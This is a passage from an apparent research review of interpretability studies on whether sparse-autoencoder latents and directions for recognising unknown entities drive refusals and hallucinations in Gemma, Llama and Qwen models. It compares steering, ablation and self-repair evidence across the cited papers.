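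Galeone and colleagues' classifier may have achieved perfect detection by picking up on spelling, since "Norlandia" looks invented. They reply that one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. This makes an explanation based only on spelling less likely, although rare names also tend to look unusual.

### Why the steering results differ

Galeone and colleagues also amplified an autoencoder latent that fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Even at 50 times its usual activation, the latent did not change how often the model declined to answer. The original steering experiment used the same model but a very different edit, so its different result doesn't necessarily contradict this one.

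| Edit | Layer | Tokens | Strength | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues: unknown-entity latent | 15 | Entity token and end-of-instruction tokens | α of 400 to 550 | Rise to nearly 100% |
| Che and Li: same latent | 15 | Entity token only | Same reading as at α = 400 | 37% to 49% |
| Che and Li: same latent | 15 | Entity token only | High natural reading | 37% to 38.5% |
| Galeone and colleagues: a different latent | 22 | Not stated | Up to 50 times its own activation | No change |

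Gemma has 26 layers, so an edit at layer 22 leaves only the last few to turn a sign of unfamiliarity into a refusal. Multiplying also differs from adding because a latent at zero stays at zero when multiplied, so this method could not affect the 12% of invented names on which the latent was inactive. We can't compare the 50-fold change with adding 400 units of a direction without knowing the latent's usual activation.

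The results are therefore compatible. One latent in the middle of the model can force refusals when researchers steer it strongly enough at enough tokens, and another latent near the end can detect invented names without affecting refusals. But Galeone and colleagues didn't test the original latents, so the layer-22 result doesn't show that those latents have no effect.

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a 2026 workshop paper by Vicentino, replicated the search for a similar latent in a larger and newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it again did not improve the model's choice of when to decline.

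### Could the tests miss a signal the model uses?

Defenders of the original interpretation can point out that a small effect from one edit doesn't prove that a signal is unimportant. Later layers may compensate for whatever the researchers removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a case in which later neurons partly cancel the output of an earlier component. Suppose a component raises the score of a refusal by 1 and later neurons respond by lowering it by 0.7. Removing the component also stops the cancelling, so the score falls by only 0.3.

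In this example, the small effect of removing the component accurately measures how much the refusal depends on it, since its net contribution was only 0.3. Compensation hides a signal's importance only if something else takes over its role when the signal is removed. Che and Li accept that this could have happened with the Llama direction, where removal had almost no effect. Compensation is a less convincing explanation for low installation scores, because installation adds a signal rather than removing one that later layers could replace.

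More likely, the latents are weak because the model spreads recognition over many of them. In Gemma, the whole direction scored higher than the unknown-entity latent on both tests, with 0.27 against 0.12 for installation and 0.61 against 0.07 for removal. Brzezinka also both raised and lowered refusals in Gemma-4-12B by steering with a whole familiarity direction.

Vicentino's results partly fit this explanation. Steering with the best latent did nothing useful, but switching off 200 latents, 0.3% of the total, had a much larger effect than switching off 200 random ones. Wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and replies that were neither right nor wrong fell from 30% to 23%. But correct answers also fell, from 8% to none, so the edit may have damaged the model's recall as well as its tendency to decline. The model was also a poor test case, because it was right about only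 8% of its "known" entities before the edit.

Controlling even a well-chosen set of latents may not be enough to keep a behaviour suppressed. In work on other behaviours, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) report in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a suppressed behaviour can return while the targeted latents stay fixed, mostly through activity that the autoencoder leaves unexplained.

The edits may also have been made in too few places. By layer 15, earlier attention heads could already have copied the recognition signal from the name to later tokens, where an edit at the entity token can't reach it. Galeone and colleagues' classifier worked at the last token of the prompt from layer 5, so some information about the name reaches that token well before layer 15.

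In the check on the refusal direction, removing it at a single token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. In the original experiment, removing the unknown-entity direction from all the model's weights also cut refusals sharply. A low removal score at the entity token is therefore weak evidence of how much the model depends on the same direction elsewhere.

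An experiment that Galeone and colleagues ran for another purpose suggests when the signal has to reach the last token. They switched off all attention from layer 17 onward, apparently on 20 questions of each kind, and refusals for invented names rose from 60% to 75%. Any information about the name that these refusals needed must therefore have reached the last token before layer 17. If the same is true of ordinary unfamiliar names, an edit at the entity token in layer 15 has only two layers of attention through which to influence the answer. Yet the Gemma direction had a removal score of 0.61 at that token and layer, so some of the signal must not yet have reached the last token.

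The same experiment also gives some evidence that weak attention to a name doesn't by itself cause refusals. Switching off late attention completely removed the two main attribute extraction heads in Gemma 2 2B, which are in layers 18 and 20, yet the model still answered 95% of questions about real things correctly. If failing to extract the fact were enough to cause a refusal, the model should have begun declining these questions. But the questions were easy, and earlier heads may already have copied the answers, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of attention on harder ones.

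The single-token objection is weaker for recall, because copying the whole residual stream at the entity token recovered nearly all the benefit of a common name. Che and Li don't report the same test for refusals, which would set an upper limit on what any signal at the name could do from layer 15 on. If copying the whole stream from an unknown name into a question about a known one produced few refusals, the latents' low scores would mainly reflect where the intervention was made. If it produced nearly all the refusals that an unknown name normally causes, the latents would be missing most of the signal.
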